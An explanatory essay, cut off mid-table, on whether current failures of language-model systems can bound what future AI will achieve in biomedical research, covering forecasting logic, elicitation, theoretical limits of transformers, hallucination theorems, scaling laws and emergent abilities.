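# Can the present limits of language-model systems bound what future AI will do in biomedical research?

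## What it means to bound future AI by present limits

Large language models are programs that read and write text. Companies and universities now build them into systems that search the scientific literature, write analysis code and propose experiments. People disagree widely about how much such systems will speed up medicine. Much of the disagreement is over the argument that because a system fails at some biomedical research task today, AI will keep failing at it for years, or for good. This argument is sometimes sound, but it always assumes that certain things will stay the same, and that assumption is easy to leave out.

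In August 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that what would work is "actually curing cancer". That month, a writer in Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that no amount of machine intelligence will cure cancer as fast as Amodei expects, because tumours, mice and patients change at their own pace and nobody has yet measured much of what a model would need to learn about them.

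The same writer imagines an enthusiast giving the standard reply that all this describes only today's models, and that billions of superintelligent systems with robots to run the laboratories would design better experiments and need fewer measurements. A commenter at Asimov Press makes that reply in earnest, arguing that an AI as able as the best researchers would need no more data than they do to design a drug, and that it might find much faster ways of getting data, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs.

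### Language models, tools and agents

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions they can check. The finished model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Recent models write out long stretches of working before they answer.

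A language model alone only turns text into text. When it is connected to tools, it can write a request that makes the surrounding software run a literature search, a statistics program or a piece of laboratory equipment and return the result as text. An agent is a model that does this in a loop, choosing a new step after each result until it finishes or its budget runs out. Success at a task therefore depends on the whole LLM-based system, which consists of the model, its tools, its instructions and the computing it may use.

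Many AI systems in medicine are not language models. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and it learned from a large public archive of shapes that biologists had measured over decades. In a September report on the slow arrival of AI-designed drugs, Fortune (2025) noted that the AI used in drug development differs greatly from the language models in office software. Disappointing results from one kind of AI are therefore weak evidence about the other.

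### From literature search to clinical trial

One example of a biomedical research project is finding a drug for a breast cancer that has stopped responding to existing treatment, and showing that it works. Researchers begin by reading what others have found. They pick a target, usually a protein that the tumour depends on, and then design or search for compounds that act on it. Much of this is dry-lab work, done on a computer. The project then moves to the wet lab, where people handle physical samples. Chemists make the compounds, and biologists test them on cells in a dish and then in animals with tumours. The few compounds that still look good go into clinical trials, first small ones to establish safety and dose, then larger ones to find out whether patients do better than on the treatment they would otherwise get. A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

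OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years, and a company spokesperson quoted in Fortune said that 90% of the industry's drug candidates fail. This is partly because each stage of testing is a poor model of the next. As Transformer points out, a breast tumour sends chemical signals to other organs before any of its cells spread, which cells in a dish can't reproduce because there are no other organs. A biopsy provides real tumour cells, but measuring a cell's contents kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells evolve resistance.

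### The form of the argument

David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, finds AI "not particularly good" at solving biology or chemistry problems, according to Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*. As a remark about March 2026 that may well be right. Turning it into a forecast about the breast cancer drug takes more:

1. LLM-based systems now fail at task X (say, choosing a target in a resistant tumour that holds up in animals).
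2. The failure has a cause C, which is enough to produce it.
3. C will persist until date T.
4. So LLM-based systems will fail at X until T.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Anyone can test whether current systems fail, and can often test the cause by supplying what seems to be missing and seeing whether the failure goes away. No test today can show whether the cause, C, will persist. The conclusion's prediction about the future depends entirely on the premise that it will, and how believable that premise is depends on what C is.

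If the system ran out of computing budget, C lasts until someone pays for more, possibly the same day. If the model was too weak, C lasts until a better one is released. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that current budget models match the flagship models of one quarter earlier on most tests of agentic and professional work. If nobody has recorded how resistant tumours change inside patients, C lasts until somebody does, regardless of the model. If the task includes waiting to see who is still in remission after five years, a better model does not remove C. A mathematical proof that no program of a certain kind can do X would make T infinite for that kind of program.

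The cause must also be "enough to produce" the limit. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, discusses an old objection that language models can never solve problems that need many steps because they perform a fixed amount of computation per token. Computation per token is still fixed, but models learned to solve such problems by spreading them over hundreds or thousands of tokens. The limit disappeared even though its cause persisted, because the cause restricted only what a model could do in a single token.

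Someone who objects that "you are describing today's models" is denying that present limits will persist. That is a fair request for a reason to expect them to persist, but it is not yet a forecast that they will end. The Asimov Press reader's version of the objection is strong because it defines the future system as equal to the best researchers. But the best researchers still need animals and trials, so a system that needs as much data as they do would need them too. The objection therefore depends on whether simulations could replace animals and trials, and the Transformer writer answers that nobody can simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. Whether that answer holds depends on biology and data, and testing a current model will not settle it.

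*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI testing, says that forecasting from present tests requires tracking every relevant factor that will change between existing and future models, and having an accurate account of how those factors produce abilities. The paper concerns forecasts of dangerous abilities, but the same requirements apply to predicting that an ability will stay absent.

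Even the premise that systems fail now is often weak, because many studies test models that are already behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They used a general index of model ability to compare the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version apart. The lag is real, but its size is uncertain. Most papers do not report when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates, and the gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.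 In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complained that researchers reacting against hype had made false claims about what the best language technology could not do. As Gringras and Salahshoor point out, a lag does not prove the negative findings wrong, and a newer model might fail the same test.

### Why successes and failures count differently

A lower bound is a level that future systems will at least match, because some system has already reached it. An upper bound is a level they will not exceed by a stated date, or ever. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish lower bounds but not upper bounds. If a system proposes a valid target for the resistant tumour, the ability exists. If it proposes a useless one, a lasting limit is only one of several possible explanations.

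Poor elicitation is the best documented of the others. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing per question. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. On one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. When another team put the same model inside better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Text formatting can also matter. Gwern experimented with the early model GPT-3 in 2020 and found that the way the system split text into tokens needlessly hurt its performance on a variety of tasks.

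In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On HealthBench, which scores answers to medical conversations against physicians' criteria, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

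The HealthBench failure rules out one candidate for C, because a shortage of tokens was evidently not what held the scores down. McFadyen and colleagues add that different tools or a different way of using the computing might do better. A critic who wants an upper bound has to rule out such candidates one at a time, and there is no general way to know that the list is complete.

A failure also becomes weaker evidence of a lasting limit when a better model replaces the one that failed. In the same experiments, later models solved a larger share of tasks than earlier ones on all six benchmarks compared across generations, including HealthBench. A third reason to discount a failure is that the test may be faulty. The answer key may contain errors, so that a right answer is marked wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, another language model graded the answers, and it can also make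 mistakes.

Lower bounds also depend on how answers are scored and what feedback the system gets. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any one of a system's submissions was right, and in about half of the runs they told the system whether each answer was correct. In the other runs, scores fell on most of the benchmarks when they counted only the first or the last submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tokens raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A cancer laboratory has to do the experiment to find out whether a target was right, so being right within several hundred guesses is a much smaller achievement there than on an exam.

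Barnett and Thiergart may also make the asymmetry stronger than a forecaster needs. They are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ask whether a failed test can prove a system safe, which requires near certainty. Someone estimating whether a drug will exist by 2035 needs only a probability. Repeated failure by well-equipped systems, across several generations of models, should lower that probability, though not to zero.

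### What exactly is the bound on?

People who disagree about AI and the breast cancer drug may be forecasting different things. One person may be predicting a benchmark score, meaning how many of a fixed set of questions on tumour biology a system will answer. Another may be predicting how well a system will do a research task, such as picking a target that later holds up in animals. Others may be predicting how many years the project will take, from the first literature search to the end of the last trial, or how many patients will live longer.

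A bound on one of these is a poor guide to the others. Good exam answers predict good answers to similar exam questions, but as Barnett and Thiergart note, real work does not come as a standard test set. Competence also need not bring speed, since a system might finish the reading and the design in a day and the trials would still take most of the time. Designing drugs that are more likely to work does not by itself shorten the time needed to prove that they do. Amodei has speculated that trials will shrink to about one year as models get better at designing drugs, but Teslo disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the most significant barrier.

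The inference also fails in the other direction, because health outcomes so far are very weak evidence of what language models can do. Transformer observes that no drug on the market carries the label "AI-discovered", but trials take years. At OpenAI's average trial length, a drug that entered its first trial in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, would finish in about the middle of 2030.

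In an interview with Fortune (2025), the cancer researcher Trey Ideker makes separate predictions about two targets. He expects AI to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. Patients whose tumours respond to nothing available, as in the example here, would need a new drug, and he would bet against AI designing one in real time for each patient by the same date. A single answer to whether AI will "solve cancer" by 2030 would not have distinguished between these targets.

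### Wide margins of error

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning, wrote in March 2025 that he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years. He would also not be surprised if, after five years, they were only better and cheaper in ordinary ways. He expects something in between and thinks it is a mistake to rule out either extreme.

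Carlini argues against confident upper bounds on what language models will do. Physics explains why towers and hot-air balloons cannot reach the Moon, but he says no such law limits language models, and people have only made a series of predictions about what the models would not do. He made one himself around 2021, when he thought that training a model to predict the next token would never yield coherent text beyond a few paragraphs. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down now which result would change their mind, and he insists on distinguishing what models "can not" do from what they "currently do not" do.

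Carlini bases his case for a plateau on spending, not on the failures of present models. NASA's budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after the agency was founded in 1958. Its share of government spending then halved within five years and never recovered, and nobody had returned to the Moon when Carlini wrote his essay. Training language models has also depended on fast-growing spending, with the cost of the largest run rising from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions five years later. If the money stops, progress may stop too, and nobody could have predicted that by testing current models. Carlini still believes that something fundamental will eventually get in the way of exponential growth, but admits he has no idea what.

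He published this a week before joining Anthropic, which he disclosed. The generations of models that McFadyen and colleagues tested came out in the year after his essay. Their steady gains are evidence against a plateau in that year, but not against a later one. His range is also about thinking tasks, such as whether a system will be choosing good targets for the breast cancer drug by 2030. But if the first patients take that drug in 2028, nobody will know before 2033 how many stayed in remission for five years.

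## Mathematical limits of language models and what they rule out

Only a mathematical proof could show that a present failure is a permanent limit. People cite several proofs about language models when they argue about what AI will never do. Each proof holds for a precisely defined machine and task, so its relevance to medicine depends on how closely that machine resembles the system a laboratory would use.

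### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process all the input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the numbers held for each token by taking weighted averages over other tokens. One pass through all the layers produces one new token. A longer input gives each layer more tokens to process but adds no layers, so within one pass, a calculation whose steps each depend on the previous one has to fit into that fixed number of layers.

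Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain how such proofs work. The prover reproduces each operation inside a layer with a small stack of gates, then joins the stacks into one circuit. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit's depth is also fixed, however long the input. A transformer that answers in one pass can therefore solve only the problems that such circuits can solve, a class called TC⁰.

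The theorem assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reports the same limit at far higher precision than is practical. Other conditions matter more. The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer may still solve short cases of a problem outside TC⁰. And Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem does not apply once the transformer can read its own earlier output.

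### Five tubes and a list of swaps

The standard example of a problem that needs many dependent steps is keeping track of objects as they change places. Suppose five sample tubes, numbered 1 to 5, stand in places 1 to 5 of a rack. A technician swaps the tubes in places 1 and 3, then those in places 3 and 5, then those in places 4 and 2. Where is tube 5? The rack starts as 1 2 3 4 5 and changes like this:

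1. After the first swap it holds 3 2 1 4 5.
2. After the second it holds 3 2 5 4 1.
3. After the third it holds 3 4 5 2 1, so tube 5 is in place 3.

Some problems that look similar have a shortcut. You can tell whether a light is on after a thousand flips of its switch by counting the flips, which threshold gates can do. Counting doesn't help with the tubes because the order of the swaps matters. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that following five objects through a list of swaps of any length lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Most computer scientists believe that it is, but nobody has proved it, so this well-known limit on transformers is conditional. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it isn't even known whether TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a running time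 that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length).

The limit also depends on the number of layers staying fixed. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and one more round each time the list doubles. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve problems of this kind if the number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

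### What written steps add

Carlini described getting around the fixed amount of computation per token by spreading a problem over many tokens. This works for the tubes if the model writes down each state of the rack, because each new state then depends only on the previous one and the next swap, which a single pass can handle. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much it adds to what a model can compute, depending on how the number of written steps grows with input length. The negative statements in the table rest on unproved conjectures like the one above.

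| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Every problem that involves tracking a fixed, finite set of states, including the tubes |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000, if the number grows as the square | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

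These results use a slightly idealised transformer. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, later proved that transformers with the standard attention mechanism can carry out any computation if they can write out enough intermediate steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives the minimum chain-of-thought lengths for several tasks, including multiplication, in a simplified type of transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

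A proof that some transformer can solve a problem doesn't mean that training will produce one that does. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this with a harder relative of the tube problem that has 60 possible states. Small transformers trained to write out each state got every length right, up to 128 steps. When they replaced the written states with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate for guessing. They then gave the problem in words to Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. With a chain of thought, it got 62% right at four steps and 29% at eight. Without one, it never got more than 3%.

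The theorem explains why accuracy fell without the chain. But Qwen3-32B did badly at eight steps even with its chain intact. Much smaller transformers handled 128 steps, so that weakness is specific to one trained model and the theorem doesn't account for it.

Newer models still have a version of this limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on long lists of changes to variables. All four did well when each change gave a variable a new value. When changes added to a variable's present value or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance once the lists reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The paper also proves that an idealised transformer can handle the additions in a single pass, so the one-pass limit cannot explain the failure on additions. A short computer program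 solves all of these problems exactly, and a laboratory that needed to track its tubes would use one.

### Long multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) makes a different argument, that errors accumulate over many steps. Long multiplication requires multiplying one number by each digit of the other and then adding the results. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of error in each of these smaller multiplications and always adds correctly. Wrong intermediate results seldom cancel out, so the chance of a wrong final answer approaches 100% as the numbers get longer. A model that has a 99% chance of getting each step right will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

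The derivation is valid, but it assumes that the error rate stays the same, and a forecaster needs to find out whether it will. At the time, even GPT-4 struggled to multiply four-digit numbers without a calculator, according to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). In the tests reported in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2% at its lowest. The low score therefore reflected a failure to elicit an ability the model already had. More reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro less, raising its score from 20.6% to 42.2%, and GPT-5 at its highest setting still got only 34.4% of standard deviations right to 15 significant digits.

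*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out their steps, but that even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones this way. This fits the theory, which allows one pass to handle short problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family tend to multiply correctly over a wider range before their first error.

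Training can also bring out an ability that looks absent. In one experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, only 10% or 25% of the examples in the first stage of training included worked steps. After that stage, the model got almost no multiplications right when it gave its most probable answer. Further training with rewards raised its accuracy to 100%.

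In practice, a calculator makes most of this irrelevant. Ordinary software multiplies whole numbers exactly, so an LLM-based system that can call it only has to detect when it needs to multiply and copy the digits correctly.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent experiment of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025. It compared models trained to reason at length with similar models that answered directly, using puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules, by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The paper concluded that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limitations as the others, but on larger puzzles.

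One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that the models' performance dropped sharply beyond about 8 disks, and that they wrote less when a puzzle was too big for them.

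*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test treated failure to write out a very long answer as failure to solve the puzzle. At five tokens per move, listing the solution for 15 disks would take more than 160,000 tokens. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several of the same models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The comment also points out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small, and that the models lost marks for failing to solve them.

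The objection about unsolvable puzzles invalidates the results on those puzzles, but it does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results. The objection about length is strong for 15 disks but weak for 9, where the full answer is only 511 moves. Accumulating errors better explain the failures at 9 disks, since a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong will spoil about 40% of its solutions. The program test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered the Tower of Hanoi program, which is a common textbook exercise. The experiment found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand, but it didn't show that the weakness is permanent or that it remains when a model can write and run a program.

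### Is hallucination unavoidable?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, such as a clinical trial that never took place. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a broader, formal definition, which counts any disagreement between the model and a function that gives the correct answer to every question. It proves that no language model can be free of hallucinations in this sense, because no model can learn every function that a computer can calculate. A model used as a general problem solver must therefore sometimes be wrong.

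Results of this type usually come from a diagonal argument. We list all the models and all the questions, then define the "correct" answer to question 1 as one that differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as one that differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. The argument works for any computer program, whatever its design, but it guarantees only one error per program, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about breast cancer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes the position in its title, which is compatible with the theorem.

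Xu and colleagues' definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the question has an answer, because the reply disagrees with that answer, although ordinary usage would not call it one. A program that answers only from a table of checked facts, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never states a falsehood, but it is of little use for research.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that even if the training text contained no errors, the objectives that developers use in training would still produce a model that makes errors. For example, three popular models all got the title of Kalai's dissertation wrong. The analysis does not depend on the transformer design and also covers models that reason or search for sources.

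Whether a model abstains depends partly on how people score it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.8. Developers can therefore reduce false statements by rewarding abstention, but they also lose some correct guesses.

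*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from Xu and colleagues' theorem that a model cannot remove all its errors by itself, so retrieval and human checks are indispensable. Checking sources helps when a source contains the answer, but in the search for a new drug, the most valuable answers are not in any source yet. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala that counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the range of documents that the training text came from. Under that definition, a correct and entirely new drug target would count as a hallucination.

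Research can tolerate some errors because experiments catch them. Laboratories already test ideas that mostly fail, and a system could be very useful if one in ten of the targets it proposed held up in animals. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that set patients' doses without supervision. The hallucination theorems are therefore a good reason to keep checking a system's output, but they give little reason to think it will discover nothing.

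### If language models are the wrong route

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long made the broader claim that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If they are right, language models will fall short, but this limits AI as a whole only if nobody builds something better by the date in question. Neither is arguing that AI will stall, since both recommend other approaches. LeCun favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and Marcus favours combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

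Some alternatives to the transformer already exist. Recurrent networks carry a running state from one token to the next, and Merrill and colleagues found that they can learn the tube problem with a single layer. They are harder to train at scale because each step depends on the one before. In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. But Merrill and colleagues later made a small change to the state-space model, another parallel design, and it also learned the problem with one layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) contains a theoretical argument, in an idealised setting, that a more expressive design can also improve faster as developers scale it up.

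A forecast that relies on a future successor to today's language models needs its own evidence. The prediction that someone will invent something better gives no date and would fit any outcome. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes a test of Olmo-3-Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers that combines transformer and recurrent layers. In theory, its design can track any finite set of states, but after ordinary training on text, it performed at chance on the swap problems at every length. Because a design can remove a mathematical limit without fixing the practical failure, a forecaster who relies on a successor should be able to name it and show that it already does better on the task in question.

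### Architecture, use or problem

A failure presented as a limit on future AI may come from the architecture, from how people run the system, or from the problem itself. The first and easiest check is to rerun the same model with more room to write, a code tool or access to sources. If it then succeeds, the failure came from how people were running it, as with GPT-5's multiplication.

If the failure remains, the next step is to try a system with a different design. If that system succeeds, the limit belongs to the first one and will last until developers adopt something else. But the fault may lie in the first system's training rather than its architecture. He and colleagues found a version of their problem that a transformer can in principle solve in one pass, yet the transformers they trained to do so got only a quarter of the longest cases right. Another round of training might remove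 a limit like that without a change of design.

Some limits come from the problem itself, so they apply to every system, including people. Some of these limits are mathematical. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems that a one-pass transformer cannot solve includes propositional satisfiability, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Most computer scientists believe that no computer can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But this limit applies to exact answers in the worst case, and a drug designer may need only a good answer to one case. Other limits of this kind come from missing information, such as measurements of living tissue that nobody has made.

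None of the theorems above settles whether AI can choose a good target for the resistant breast tumour, because that task is not an exact calculation on inputs of unlimited length. But if a language model fails at it even with long reasoning and good tools, and so do other kinds of AI and a team of experienced oncologists with the same data, then the data most likely do not contain the answer.

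## Scaling laws and capability trends

Forecasters mostly extrapolate from past progress to estimate when AI will choose good targets for the resistant breast tumour, because no theorem gives a date. A full extrapolation has three steps, each supported by weaker evidence than the one before. The forecaster first predicts how far a model's error at guessing the next token will fall as developers use more computing for training. The forecaster then converts that error into a score on some task, and finally converts the score into a date by assuming how fast computing and methods will improve.

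### From computing to training loss

Developers use a measure called loss to track how badly a model predicts text. They take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average these values over a large body of text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, but no model can reach that because text is not fully predictable. For example, a medical note that begins "the patient returned on" could continue with any day of the week.

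A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to a model's size, training data or computing. Researchers fit it to the losses of many trained models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from their experiments. The computing C that a training run needs is roughly proportional to N times D. If developers divide it between N and D in the best way, the formula reduces to a power law:

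L − E is proportional to C^(−ab/(a + b))

Suppose a and b are both 0.3, so the exponent is −0.15. Ten times as much computing then removes about 29% of the avoidable loss, and 100 times as much removes half. Each further halving requires another 100-fold increase in computing.

The relationship between scale and loss is the best-supported step in the argument. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that scaling curves for loss span more than seven orders of magnitude. Yet the two most influential studies disagreed on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than data, and developers trained several early models on too little text as a result. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate.

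Some of this trouble comes from careless tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256.

Even a well-fitted scaling law becomes uncertain far from its data. Fits to independent samples of 128 training runs agreed closely near the tested sizes but gave very different values for the term E, which dominates the loss at large scale. The same problem affected a comparison of two transformer designs, one of which scaled better over the whole tested range. In the extrapolation, the other design overtook it if each had its own E, but never if they shared one.

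### From loss to task scores

A lower loss is useful only if it brings better answers. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's models but improved cleanly in another's, although the two groups used some of the same training text. The experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

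Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by skipping the loss. They argue that predicting loss first and then accuracy compounds the errors of both steps. Instead, they fitted accuracy Q directly to training computing C:

−log Q = A/C^α

In one study, researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. A scaling law fitted to the smaller runs predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a similar error for models trained with about 18 times more compute, using a proxy measure instead of compute to make the predictions.

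These successes are compatible with the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues kept the design fixed and controlled the training data and its ratio to model size, but developers change all three between generations. They also excluded from their fits any run that scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. The method therefore works for tasks that models can already partly do, whereas arguments from present failure are usually about tasks that models cannot do at all.

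These forecasts also cover only a short time. Rahman and Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in 2024 that the computing used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, a 6.7-fold increase takes about 16 months and an 18-fold increase about two years. Krajewski and colleagues describe one longer-range forecast, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of coding problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing. Even in that case, results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

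### Sudden jumps in ability

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until accuracy jumped in the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations to train.

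The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters without that change. The proposed cause was wrong, so a forecast that relied on it would also have been wrong.

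Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. If errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy therefore appears to jump when only whole answers are marked, even though accuracy per digit improves steadily. Quanta Magazine reports that the three researchers found this gradual improvement on addition problems once they changed the metric.

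*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, across 19 models, scores on multi-step problems stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose abruptly. A regression fitted to the smaller models correctly predicted how the larger ones would do on every step except the last, which was simple division. The paper suggests that accumulated errors produced the jump.

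The choice of metric does not fully explain sudden jumps in ability. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that giving no credit for partial answers could hide gradual progress, but they also found jumps on classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found some abilities that appear only once loss falls below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with the same loss can also differ greatly in these abilities when the test material differs from the training material.

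A finer measure helps a forecaster only if it predicts the result that matters. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved on six tasks while scores were still near chance, but the improvement did not let them predict when scores would rise. In drug discovery, the result that matters is often all-or-nothing, because a compound that binds its target but poisons the liver is useless. A score of zero on the full task is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit, and steady gains on its parts do little to show that success is near.

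### Why early scores do not fix the ceiling

Many forecasters fit a curve to scores by date, without using computing power or loss. Because a score cannot pass 100%, they often use an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling.

Suppose that the best systems score 5.0%, 9.5% and 17.4% on a test of choosing tumour targets in years 0, 1 and 2. The odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, are 1 to 19, then 2 to 19, then 4 to 19. They double every year, so the scores fit an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. An S-curve with a ceiling of 40% also passes within half a point of all three scores, if the ratio of the score to its distance from 40 starts at 5/35 and grows by a factor of 2.3 each year.

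| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.9% |
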